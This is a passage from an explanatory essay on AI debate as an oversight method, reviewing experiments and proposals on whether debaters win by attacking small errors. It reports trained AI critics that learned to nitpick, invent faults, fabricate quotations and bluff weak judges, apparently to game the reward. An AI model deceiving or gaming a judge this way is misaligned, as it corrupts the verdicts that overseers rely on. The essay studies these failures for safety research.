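These results conflict less than they seem to. The five-point effect that Dreyfuss and Raux found would be worth about two and a half cents on a $0.50 reward. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about five cents, and their results are compatible with a true difference of up to about three cents. Their participants' survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall significantly more after easy errors, so easy errors may have lowered participants' opinion of AI without changing their bids enough for the experiment to detect.

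The design could also have hidden a reaction to the kind of error. The new diagrams included both simple and complex ones. Someone who had watched the tool fail at simple diagrams and succeed at complex ones could sensibly bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, leaving the average bid about the same. Before bidding, participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which may have drawn their attention to the number of errors rather than the kind.

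Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people, but everyone knows what they can do. In this experiment, both patterns were easy to notice because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. The parenting chatbot's mistakes had no such pattern, so parents couldn't tell which questions were safe to ask. The researchers propose testing this idea by linking errors to something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels.

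Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Other participants showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, which they found among dozens of comparisons. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but the result still needs to be replicated.

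### Do people give up on AI after seeing it err?

In 2015, before today's chatbots, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the best-known result about how people react to machine errors, which they called algorithm aversion. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stopped using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and were harsher on them than on human advisers.

High expectations could explain some of this. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of initial estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person. Anyone who believes a source is always right has to abandon that belief after a single error, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

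Other researchers have found that people often trust machines too much, or prefer their advice to a person's. According to Anthis and colleagues, how people react depends on things like whether the task seems objective and whether they can overrule the algorithm. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, participants still rated the AI above an equally accurate person after 15 rounds of feedback, by about 0.6 questions out of 12 when both performed well and 0.2 when both performed poorly. This result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give up on AI once it makes mistakes.

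People at work also trust AI too little or too much. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite evidence that retail managers override good pricing advice because they don't trust the software, and that radiologists abandon correct diagnoses when an AI gives a wrong one. In their mathematical model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI. Workers who underestimate the AI still benefit when it improves, though less than they could, while those who overestimate it may cut their effort so much that results get worse as the AI improves.

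## Can an AI debater win by attacking small errors?

So far the port official has mostly had to interpret real mistakes. In a debate, she often hears about a mistake from an opponent who gains by reporting it. The opponent chooses which mistakes to mention and how serious to make them sound, and can also invent some.

Suppose Model B considers three objections to Model A's case. It could point out that the laboratory covered the steel with far less concrete than a sea wall would. If the additive speeds up rust only under such a thin layer, Model A has made a material error. Model B could instead argue that nobody should trust a case that rests on a misdated study. The date is wrong, but this objection exaggerates a slip. Or Model B could invent a fault by claiming that the researchers tested only three blocks, when they tested 30.

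A debater can mislead a judge by inventing a fault or by exaggerating a minor one, and each takes a different check to catch. The official can expose an invented fault by looking for it in the study. An exaggerated fault really is in the study, so she also has to ask whether the conclusion would survive a correction. If she doesn't ask, she will reward nitpicking. But if that is all she asks, she will reward lying, because a debater can invent a fault that would overturn the conclusion if it were real.

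### A critic trained to win

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows which objections a critic learns to make when its reward depends on winning. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

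The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to a proposer rewarded directly for correct answers (77.3%). This gain is small and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with a critic, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

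Early in training, the critic often conceded a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it had developed two main tactics. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. It also nitpicked the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were real or complex.

In one sample debate, the critic found a material error. The proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums. It worked out a lower limit for one sum and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the sum couldn't, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the right one is about 15.97. The difference is tiny, but it was material because the problem asked for an exact value.

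Skipped steps are harder to classify, because a gap is only a slip if the final answer is still right. Kenton and colleagues don't report how many gaps led to wrong answers, so the critic's success in pointing to gaps doesn't prove that it was finding material errors. But the judge's verdicts were about as accurate late in training as early on, which would be surprising if the critic had been winning mainly with harmless gaps.

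The critic also invented faults. In another sample debate, it called a correct solution's use of a formula "incorrect and contradictory" because the proposer had dealt with a special case separately, which was a valid step. The judge checked the algebra, tested both of the proposer's answers and accepted the solution.

### Why nitpicking pays even when it loses

The critic rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes by nitpicking the wording, but it occasionally won some, and every vote against the proposer increased its reward.

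Suppose that when the critic concedes, a correct solution gets all eight votes and the critic gets no reward. If one nitpick in five wins a single vote, nitpicking gets the critic an average reward of 0.025. Training favours nitpicking because even this small reward is more than the critic gets by honestly conceding. Telling critics to raise only material flaws made no difference for the same reason, since a critic that obeyed gave up this average reward whenever the proposer was right.

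A critic that searches a long solution hard enough will nearly always find a fault, so one fault found this way is weak evidence of incompetence. A developer could reward the critic only when it wins a majority of the votes. Most nitpicks would then gain it nothing, but the reward would also give both sides less information, because a solution that won five of the eight votes would be rewarded the same as one that won all eight.

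The critic's habits don't seem to come from an inability to recognise correct solutions. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the judge's job, and it learned to classify solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it only for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge may have made this hard to learn, either because its votes were too erratic or because it stuck too closely to its first impression.

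### When the judge can't check the objection

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and it put its accusations in bold or capital letters.

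When the critic did raise a valid point against this judge, it was nearly always a transcription mistake by the proposer. These mistakes are a lot like Model A's wrong date, because the critic can show one in a single line and a judge can confirm it without following the argument. Some are material, because a wrongly copied number can carry through to the final answer, while others affect only the line they appear in. Kenton and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind, so "valid" here means only that the mistake existed.

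The critic's tactics depended on what the judge could check. A bluff usually failed against a judge that worked through the algebra, so it was worth finding a real gap. When the judge couldn't do the algebra, bluffing was easier and worked just as well. The port official is somewhere between these two judges, because she can't assess the chemistry but can look up a quotation. The experiments with story questions used software that checked quotations automatically. Such software would stop a critic from inventing quotations, but not from quoting a real slip and calling it fatal.

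### How a proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

Another team trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 and got a more worrying result. Kenton and colleagues describe it as concurrent work with a similar design, in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. The critic learned to condemn solutions in very harsh terms, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones, even as the proposer became more accurate.

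Both can happen because a proposer can learn from a judge who rejects most correct solutions, as long as that judge rejects wrong ones even more often. The proposer learns from how much reward an attempt gets compared with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic becomes harsh, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer now loses most debates even when it is right, but a correct solution is six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so solving the problem is still the best way to get reward.

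The proposer learns less from each debate, because the gap between correct and wrong solutions has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. If the judge started rejecting everything, the proposer would learn nothing.

It's hard to tell which kind of spurious critique caused the harm. The critic typically called a solution incomplete or said that it fell short of a full proof, which could refer to a real gap that didn't affect the answer or to no gap at all. The evidence is also thin. The team reported a single run of each design, and accuracy also rose in the runs without a critic, so the critic can't explain all of the improvement. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the other team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to a few hundred words.

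One of Kenton and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They instructed both the proposer and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored the instruction, apparently because it could win more easily with correct solutions. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing it. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

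Whether a dishonest critic is a problem therefore depends on what the debate is for. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they discard the critic and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Even if the critic lies, they consider the debate to be working correctly as long as the proposer learns to give correct and well-behaved answers. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a better proposer, but it doesn't help the port official, who has to act on the verdict. If the judge rejects most correct arguments, she will turn down safe additives while keeping out few additional dangerous ones.

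### How often untrained critics object to correct answers

A critic behaves much better when it hasn't been trained to win and is free to agree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic decided whether the proposer's answer was right. Some tasks were logic puzzles, in which the model works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The others were programming problems, where an answer was correct if the program passed hidden tests.

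The researchers report that the critic fabricated an objection in 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. These are shares of all debates, including those in which the critic agreed. A judge who has just heard an objection needs to know instead what share of objections are unfounded, which can be calculated from the same results.

| Debaters (and judge) | Task | Answers the critic objected to | Objections that were unfounded | Wrong answers the critic accepted |
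|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini 3 Flash) | Logic | 30% | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | Logic | 21% | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Qwen3.5-35B) | Programming | 23% | 15% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B (gpt-oss-20B) | Programming | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3-4B) | Programming | 33% | 33% | 37% |

All five critics missed real errors more often than they objected to correct answers. Their objections were still strong evidence of an error. The larger Qwen critic was about 15 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a correct one, and even the smallest critic was nearly four times as likely. By comparison, slips in clinical trials and psychology papers had likelihood ratios of only about two. But if training has taught a critic to object to almost everything, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objects and can learn only from the content of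 the objection.

"Fabricated" is too strong a word for some of these objections, because the researchers count every objection to a correct answer. That would include an honest misreading, or a real slip by the proposer that the critic wrongly thought fatal. In one logic puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. In a programming debate, the critic traced the code by hand, left out a subtraction and concluded that the program failed. In both cases, the critic stuck to its objection after the proposer pointed out the mistake.

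The researchers think false objections were more common in programming because it is easier to make them plausible there. A false rule for a grid has to fit several examples that the judge can see, while a false trace of a program can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run it.

A critic can also be right about a fault that affects only an answer's score. When the same researchers audited BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, they found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a value for each day in a range, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test accepted only nine. A critic could truthfully warn that a program returning all ten would fail the test, even though the program did what the task asked.

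OpenAI researchers found a related trade-off in 2024 with critics that reviewed AI-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts that these critics helped people find flaws but could also hallucinate problems. A critic that reports more possible problems will usually find more bugs but also raise more nitpicks. Suppose 30 out of 100 programs contain a bug. A cautious critic finds 15 of the bugs and raises 10 nitpicks, while an eager one finds 24 bugs and raises 96 nitpicks. The eager critic is better for someone with time to check all 120 objections. A judge who can check only a few should prefer the cautious critic, because 60% of its objections are real, compared with 20% of the eager critic's.

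### Do judges check the critic's claims?

Adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairings. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 19% in consultancy to 8% in debate for the Gemini models, from 30% to 19% for Claude Opus, and from 20% to 12% for the larger Qwen pairing. In the other two, it fell by only about one percentage point. The judges improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers, and in every pairing they rejected correct answers no more often than in consultancy. Critics that were free to agree didn't win much with spurious critiques.

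The researchers found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge in these pairings treated the critic's objections as claims to check, while the other two judges tended to summarise them. Neither condition held in the unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

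In one of the programming debates, the judge caught a faulty program by checking the critic's claim. The task was to build a tree in which certain sizes added up to a given total, and the program accepted totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total. The judge rederived the formula, worked through a three-node tree of its own and rejected the program.

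The gpt-oss judge did much worse in a debate about a program that gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic pointed this out but wrongly said that the program would print 0, when it would print 4. The correct output was 1, so the program was wrong either way. The judge rejected the objection, though not because of the critic's error. It wrongly claimed that the program contained a line for handling zero.

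Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts to measure how often judges checked the answer themselves. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%, while the three successful judges stayed at 88% or more. No person has checked these ratings against the transcripts, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for occasional rating errors to explain.

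In a later analysis, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) conclude that the successful judges were probably accepting the critic's view without checking it, although they were told to verify the solution themselves. When the critic was wrong rather than right, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it recognised the right verdict) fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

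The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder for judges too, which would explain some of the fall. A fairer test would measure how the same judges do on the same questions without a critic. The two findings are also compatible, because the review measured checking only in correct verdicts. Judges may check carefully when the critic is right but accept its mistakes when it is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues also added mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight combinations of models and task. They report that debate helped in five of the eight and had no effect on "the other two", apparently a slip, since their figures show three without a clear improvement. The mathematics results suggest that debate's lead over consultancy partly reflects how misleading consultancy is. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, the gpt-oss judge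 scored 0.75 with a critic, 0.68 after hearing the proposer defend its own solution, and 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The smaller Qwen judge scored higher when it saw only the solution (0.63) than after a full debate (0.58).

Telling judges to be sceptical doesn't reliably help. For the programming tasks, the researchers originally warned the judge that the proposer's defence was biased and required it to trace an example through the code. In one debate, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing still overruled both debaters because of a bug it had invented, although the line just above ruled that bug out. When the researchers removed the sceptical instructions, this judge's score in consultancies rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its score in debates barely changed, which roughly halved debate's lead. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were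 in a format the software couldn't read.

### Word limits and rebuttals

The most effective restriction in the DeepMind experiment was a limit on the length of the critic's visible output. Without it, Kenton and colleagues report, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to the fact that it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack.

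They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and the proposer's peak accuracy was similar with each. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Even with the limits, the critic wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Kenton and colleagues worry that a short limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. If so, it could push critics towards small mistakes. With only 50 words, Model B might have to settle for attacking the wrong date because it has no room to explain why a tank isn't like the sea. But a limit does force the critic to choose which errors to raise. Without one, the critic can list the date, a misspelling and five other trifles, and a judge who is impressed by length may count them all.

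A rebuttal turn lets the proposer answer the critic before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues found that adding one didn't help with the standard judge. With the weakened judge, it made the verdicts more accurate for longer, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge also resumed discussing mathematical details. But in its rebuttals, the proposer picked up the critic's bad habits, including writing in capital letters and making accusations.

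In one of these debates, the critic asked the judge to look closely at the proposer's calculus without naming a mistake. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, although one version of the critic's instructions told it to do this if it couldn't find a flaw. The proposer replied that the calculus was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The answer followed from the algebra alone, so even a real mistake in the calculus wouldn't have affected it.

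Rebuttals added almost nothing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the smallest judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the share of wrong verdicts stayed about the same. The two studies may differ because a critic that has learned to bluff gives the proposer much more to correct than an untrained critic that objects only when it sees a problem.

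Who speaks last also matters. In the other team's mathematics experiment, the critic had the final word. In the version with more turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then condemn it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Even a proposer with the last word will find some objections easier to answer than others. If Model B claims that the study tested only three blocks, Model A can quote the sentence that gives the number as 30. If Model B points out the wrong date, Model A has to admit the mistake and then persuade the official that it doesn't matter, and she may not know enough about corrosion to judge whether that's true.

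## Can an honest AI debater lose because of its own small errors?

Suppose Model A is honest and gets 99% of its claims right. If it makes 50 claims in a debate and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If any false claim loses the debate, an opponent who finds every error could beat Model A that often, even if none of the errors mattered to its conclusion. A dishonest debater would lose about as often if it told one lie that its opponent exposed 40% of the time and the rest of its case was accurate.

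Model A could reduce its risk to about 10% by making only ten claims. To make 50 claims with a risk of 5%, it would have to get no more than about one claim in 1,000 wrong. The rule therefore favours short arguments, even though detail gives the official more to check.

The 40% figure is too high if errors cluster in a few answers. If Model A makes no errors in nine answers out of ten and gets 10% of its claims wrong in the tenth, its average error rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of its 50-claim answers contain an error. The rule then does less harm, because the answers it penalizes have five false claims on average and probably deserve suspicion.

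Researchers who design debates have a good reason to let a single false claim decide some of them, although people wouldn't judge an ordinary conversation this way.

### Why one contested claim can settle a debate

Irving and colleagues want debates to stay short even when the full argument is enormous. They compare this to the board game Go, where the best move depends on every way the game could continue, but one game between strong players is good evidence of which move was better, and a novice can count the final score. In recursive debate, the opponent contests one part of an argument, the first debater supports that part with narrower claims, and the opponent contests one of those, so the judge has to check only the last and smallest claim.

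In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. One debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says there are eight. The first also says that five of them are no larger than 10, which the second disputes. They then narrow the disagreement to the numbers from 6 to 10, where the judge can see that 7 is the only prime.

This deters lying because, no matter how the first debater divides the false total of nine primes between the two halves of the range, the count for at least one half must be wrong. An opponent who can count the primes will find that half. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 rounds of halving are enough to reach a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts for the halves add up in each round and whether the last number is prime.

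Nearly every error in such a debate is material, so a debater rarely loses under the rule because of an immaterial error, but it can happen. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that there are eight primes up to 20, but puts five in the lower half and three in the upper, when each half has four. The two mistakes cancel out, so the total is still right, but the opponent can contest the count of five and win.

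In ordinary arguments, many claims matter much less than this. If the debate about the additive narrows to the date of the study, the judge will rule correctly on the date but may rule wrongly on the additive. Barnes and colleagues ask the judge to decide whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. This test doesn't protect Model A, because Model B's correction of the date does make Model A's case more accurate.

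Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence need a different rule, because one false piece may barely change the overall strength of the evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. If Model A gives 70% confidence that the study dates from 2019, an opponent who supplies the correct date does little damage to Model A's argument.

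Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge favours the debater whose estimate was closer to the outcome, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. To reward honesty, the judge has to make the penalty for being wrong grow steeply with the confidence the debater claimed.

### Does catching one debater in a falsehood show that the other is right?

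Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If a judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, that debater should lose. They reasoned that spotting a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole cases.

They knew the assumption might be false. They argued that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy when the assumption is true, then honesty is the best way to play, however judges decide debates between two liars. But they hadn't fully worked out how the assumption would affect training AI models.

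An honest debater that makes mistakes is a harder case. Some researchers have objected in online discussions that catching one side in a falsehood doesn't show that the other side is right. Suppose the official knows that one debater is honest and the other isn't, but has no idea which. An honest debater has a 40% chance of making at least one false claim, and a dishonest one has a 90% chance. If all she learns is that Model A made a false claim somewhere, the odds that Model A is the dishonest one rise from even to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If she always sided with Model B in such cases, she would side against the honest debater 31% of the time.

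Early in training, both debaters may argue badly. If each has a 99% chance of making a false claim, a judge who finds one learns nothing about which debater is honest.

However, a judge who follows the evidence gives debaters little reason to avoid immaterial lies. If a lie about the date doesn't change the official's mind about the additive, it doesn't change her verdict, and Model A learns that it can tell such lies without penalty. Courts face a similar choice with the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything", but AI developers can reward debaters separately from deciding the question, which courts usually can't do. The official could conclude that the additive causes rust and still take a point from Model A for a false claim.

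### Letting a debater concede

In the simplest version of debate, an honest debater should lose if it changes its mind. Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was good enough to beat Alaska. They accept that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are describing the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. But a debater that still gets 1% of its claims wrong will sometimes need to correct itself.

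The rules that Barnes and colleagues tried in late 2019 are more forgiving. Each debater makes two to four short claims, and the other can object to them. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, and a conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own case. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

If Model B says that the study appeared in 2016, Model A can agree, and the debate moves on to the tank experiment. If Model A insists on 2019, it may lose the whole debate over a date. These rules mainly punish debaters for defending their slips. The official may still trust Model A less than she should after it concedes, and the rules can't prevent that.

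Irving and colleagues mention another way to remove the motive for defending mistakes, which is to have a separate AI system make each statement. The judge scores each debater only on its own statement, so a new debater has no reason to defend an earlier debater's lie or "unintentional misstatement". But scoring each statement is harder than choosing an overall winner. For example, an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes.

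The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a points system for debate that makes conceding attractive. After each statement, the judge decides whether it decisively defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. A speaker who concedes, or who says something unconvincing, gets no points.

Suppose a debater earns one point for a convincing reply and loses two if the opponent then defeats it. If the opponent will defeat it with probability p, the reply is worth 1 − 2p points on average, so the debater should concede if p is more than one half. The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate can end at any time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends right after a false but convincing reply, and the opponent will certainly expose the reply otherwise. On average, the debater would gain 0.1 points by lying if the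 penalty were one point, but loses 0.8 points when it is two.

Under this system, Model B gains nothing by correcting the date unless the official thinks the correction defeats Model A's case. That would remove the small but steady reward that led critics to nitpick in the Google DeepMind experiment. The system still depends on how well the official understands the argument. If she wrongly thinks the date is decisive, Model A loses two points, though it can regain one by explaining why the date isn't decisive.

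The essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring, as its author later admitted. If a dishonest debater can always find a convincing reply, a judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, however many points each reply earns. The payoffs also aren't zero-sum, so both debaters can do better by not pointing out each other's errors. Irving and colleagues have a similar worry about rewarding both sides for honesty, since the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

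### Probabilities instead of a single flaw

The rule that an opponent must point to a false claim can also protect a liar. Suppose a debater falsely says a huge number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain the number isn't prime. But finding a factor could take far more computing than either debater can do, so the opponent knows there is a false claim but not which one it is. If it contests the wrong range, it loses.

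*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. A prover breaks its argument into sub-claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then says which probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that sub-claim in the next round. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

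If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks will probably be true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns little. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw as long as it has the right level of uncertainty about each claim.

Honest provers do well under this system if their arguments don't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

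They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. If there are 60 studies, 40 support the drug, and 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. This argument has a ρ of 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance is practically zero. An argument that fails if any of 50 claims is false has a ρ of 50. With the same error rate, it has a 40% chance of failing if the errors are independent, and up to 50% if they are spread out in the worst possible way.

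Whether an honest debater can make small errors and still win depends on how its argument is structured as well as on how many errors it makes. Misreporting one of 60 studies that separately support a conclusion is a minor error, but one false step in a 50-step chain of reasoning is material because the conclusion depends on every step.

Under this method, an honest prover can lose without making any mistake. If its only argument is too fragile, the estimator can defeat it by doubting many sub-claims slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and because they think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend on many imprecise claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the result as no answer instead of a false one. That is reasonable when a wrong answer would be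 dangerous, but the official must then decide what to do about her sea wall without an answer from the debate.

The mathematical guarantee for honest provers covers only questions on which the prover would answer every sub-claim correctly. With 50 sub-claims and a 1% error rate on each, the guarantee leaves out about 40% of questions. An honest prover that makes an error may still win, but nobody has proved that it will.

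An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others, when it should have used each sub-claim's overall probability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, which mattered to the proof but did not invalidate the paper's idea.

### What human judges do

These rules work only if judges can follow them. In experiments with people in 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. A year later, the story experiment by Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed the difference to the fact that their judges could let a debate run until they were ready to decide, could question the debaters, and couldn't read the story themselves, which gave the debaters a larger advantage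 in knowledge. Questions would be especially useful to a judge who has just heard about a slip, because she can ask what depends on it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues later tested judges who had already formed an opinion (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant that was wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

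Having an opponent in the discussion seems to help judges keep a correct opinion. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, which have no opponent, and in 8.6% of debates. This helps an honest debater whose opponent is misleading the judge, but the experiment doesn't show how judges treat the honest debater's own mistakes.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total and found that debate helped people but consultancy didn't. About half started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge read one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

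Debate may be a little less powerful than it looks here, because the judges who read debates started below 50% accuracy. If the debates had only confused them and made them guess, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Only the last seven or eight percentage points of the gain are hard to explain by guessing.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about short detective mysteries. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical manipulation unrelated to the truth of its case. On average, this shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

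By Liu and colleagues' figures, the judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two suspects. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But there were only four mysteries, and each kept the same order in every version, so the side with the true culprit may have spoken first in the easier ones.

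Some judges discounted a debater for manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. But they were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The researchers had applied the manipulations equally to the right and wrong sides, so noticing one gave no clue to the truth. Participants were asked about manipulation only after giving their verdict, so some may have accused a side because they had already rejected it.

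In Liu and colleagues' study, the closest evidence on slips comes from judges who relied on inconsistencies. The researchers analysed explanations from 242 people, nine of whom gave a contradiction as their main reason. All nine found the culprit, but all nine had read the easiest mystery. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and two of those eight chose the manipulated side. Nine people are too few to settle anything, and the contradictions could have been in a suspect's story, which is evidence about the crime, rather than in what a debater said.

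### Would several judges be fairer than one?

If judges react differently to a slip, the others on a panel might outvote those who overreact. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest case because of a slip. If their reactions are independent, a three-judge panel will reject it by majority vote 22% of the time, and a five-judge panel 16% of the time.

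A panel makes a wrongful rejection more likely if most judges tend to overreact to small errors. If each has a 60% chance of overreacting, a majority of three will wrongly reject the case 65% of the time. A panel can therefore correct for erratic judges, but not for a common belief that careless people can't be trusted.

In Carro and colleagues' results, accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Under weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any human group. Most of this gain came from the debates, since individual judges in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Majority voting added about one percentage point to that, and weighting added about three more. They calculated both results from judgments they had already collected, so neither method has been tested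 in its own experiment.

Giving confident judges more weight helps only if they are more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that they were, and people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in the detective debates, people who chose the top two of seven confidence levels were right less than half the time. A wrong date could make judges more overconfident, because catching a definite mistake may make them feel sure of their verdict even when the mistake has no bearing on it.

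Judges who deliberated in small groups were no more accurate after discussing the debate (62.2%) than after reading it (63.0%). In three-member panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. On panels of seven different AI judges, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A judge who understands that a wrong date doesn't matter is more likely to lose the argument when the others on the panel all think alike.

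### Do judges give too much weight to what they can check?

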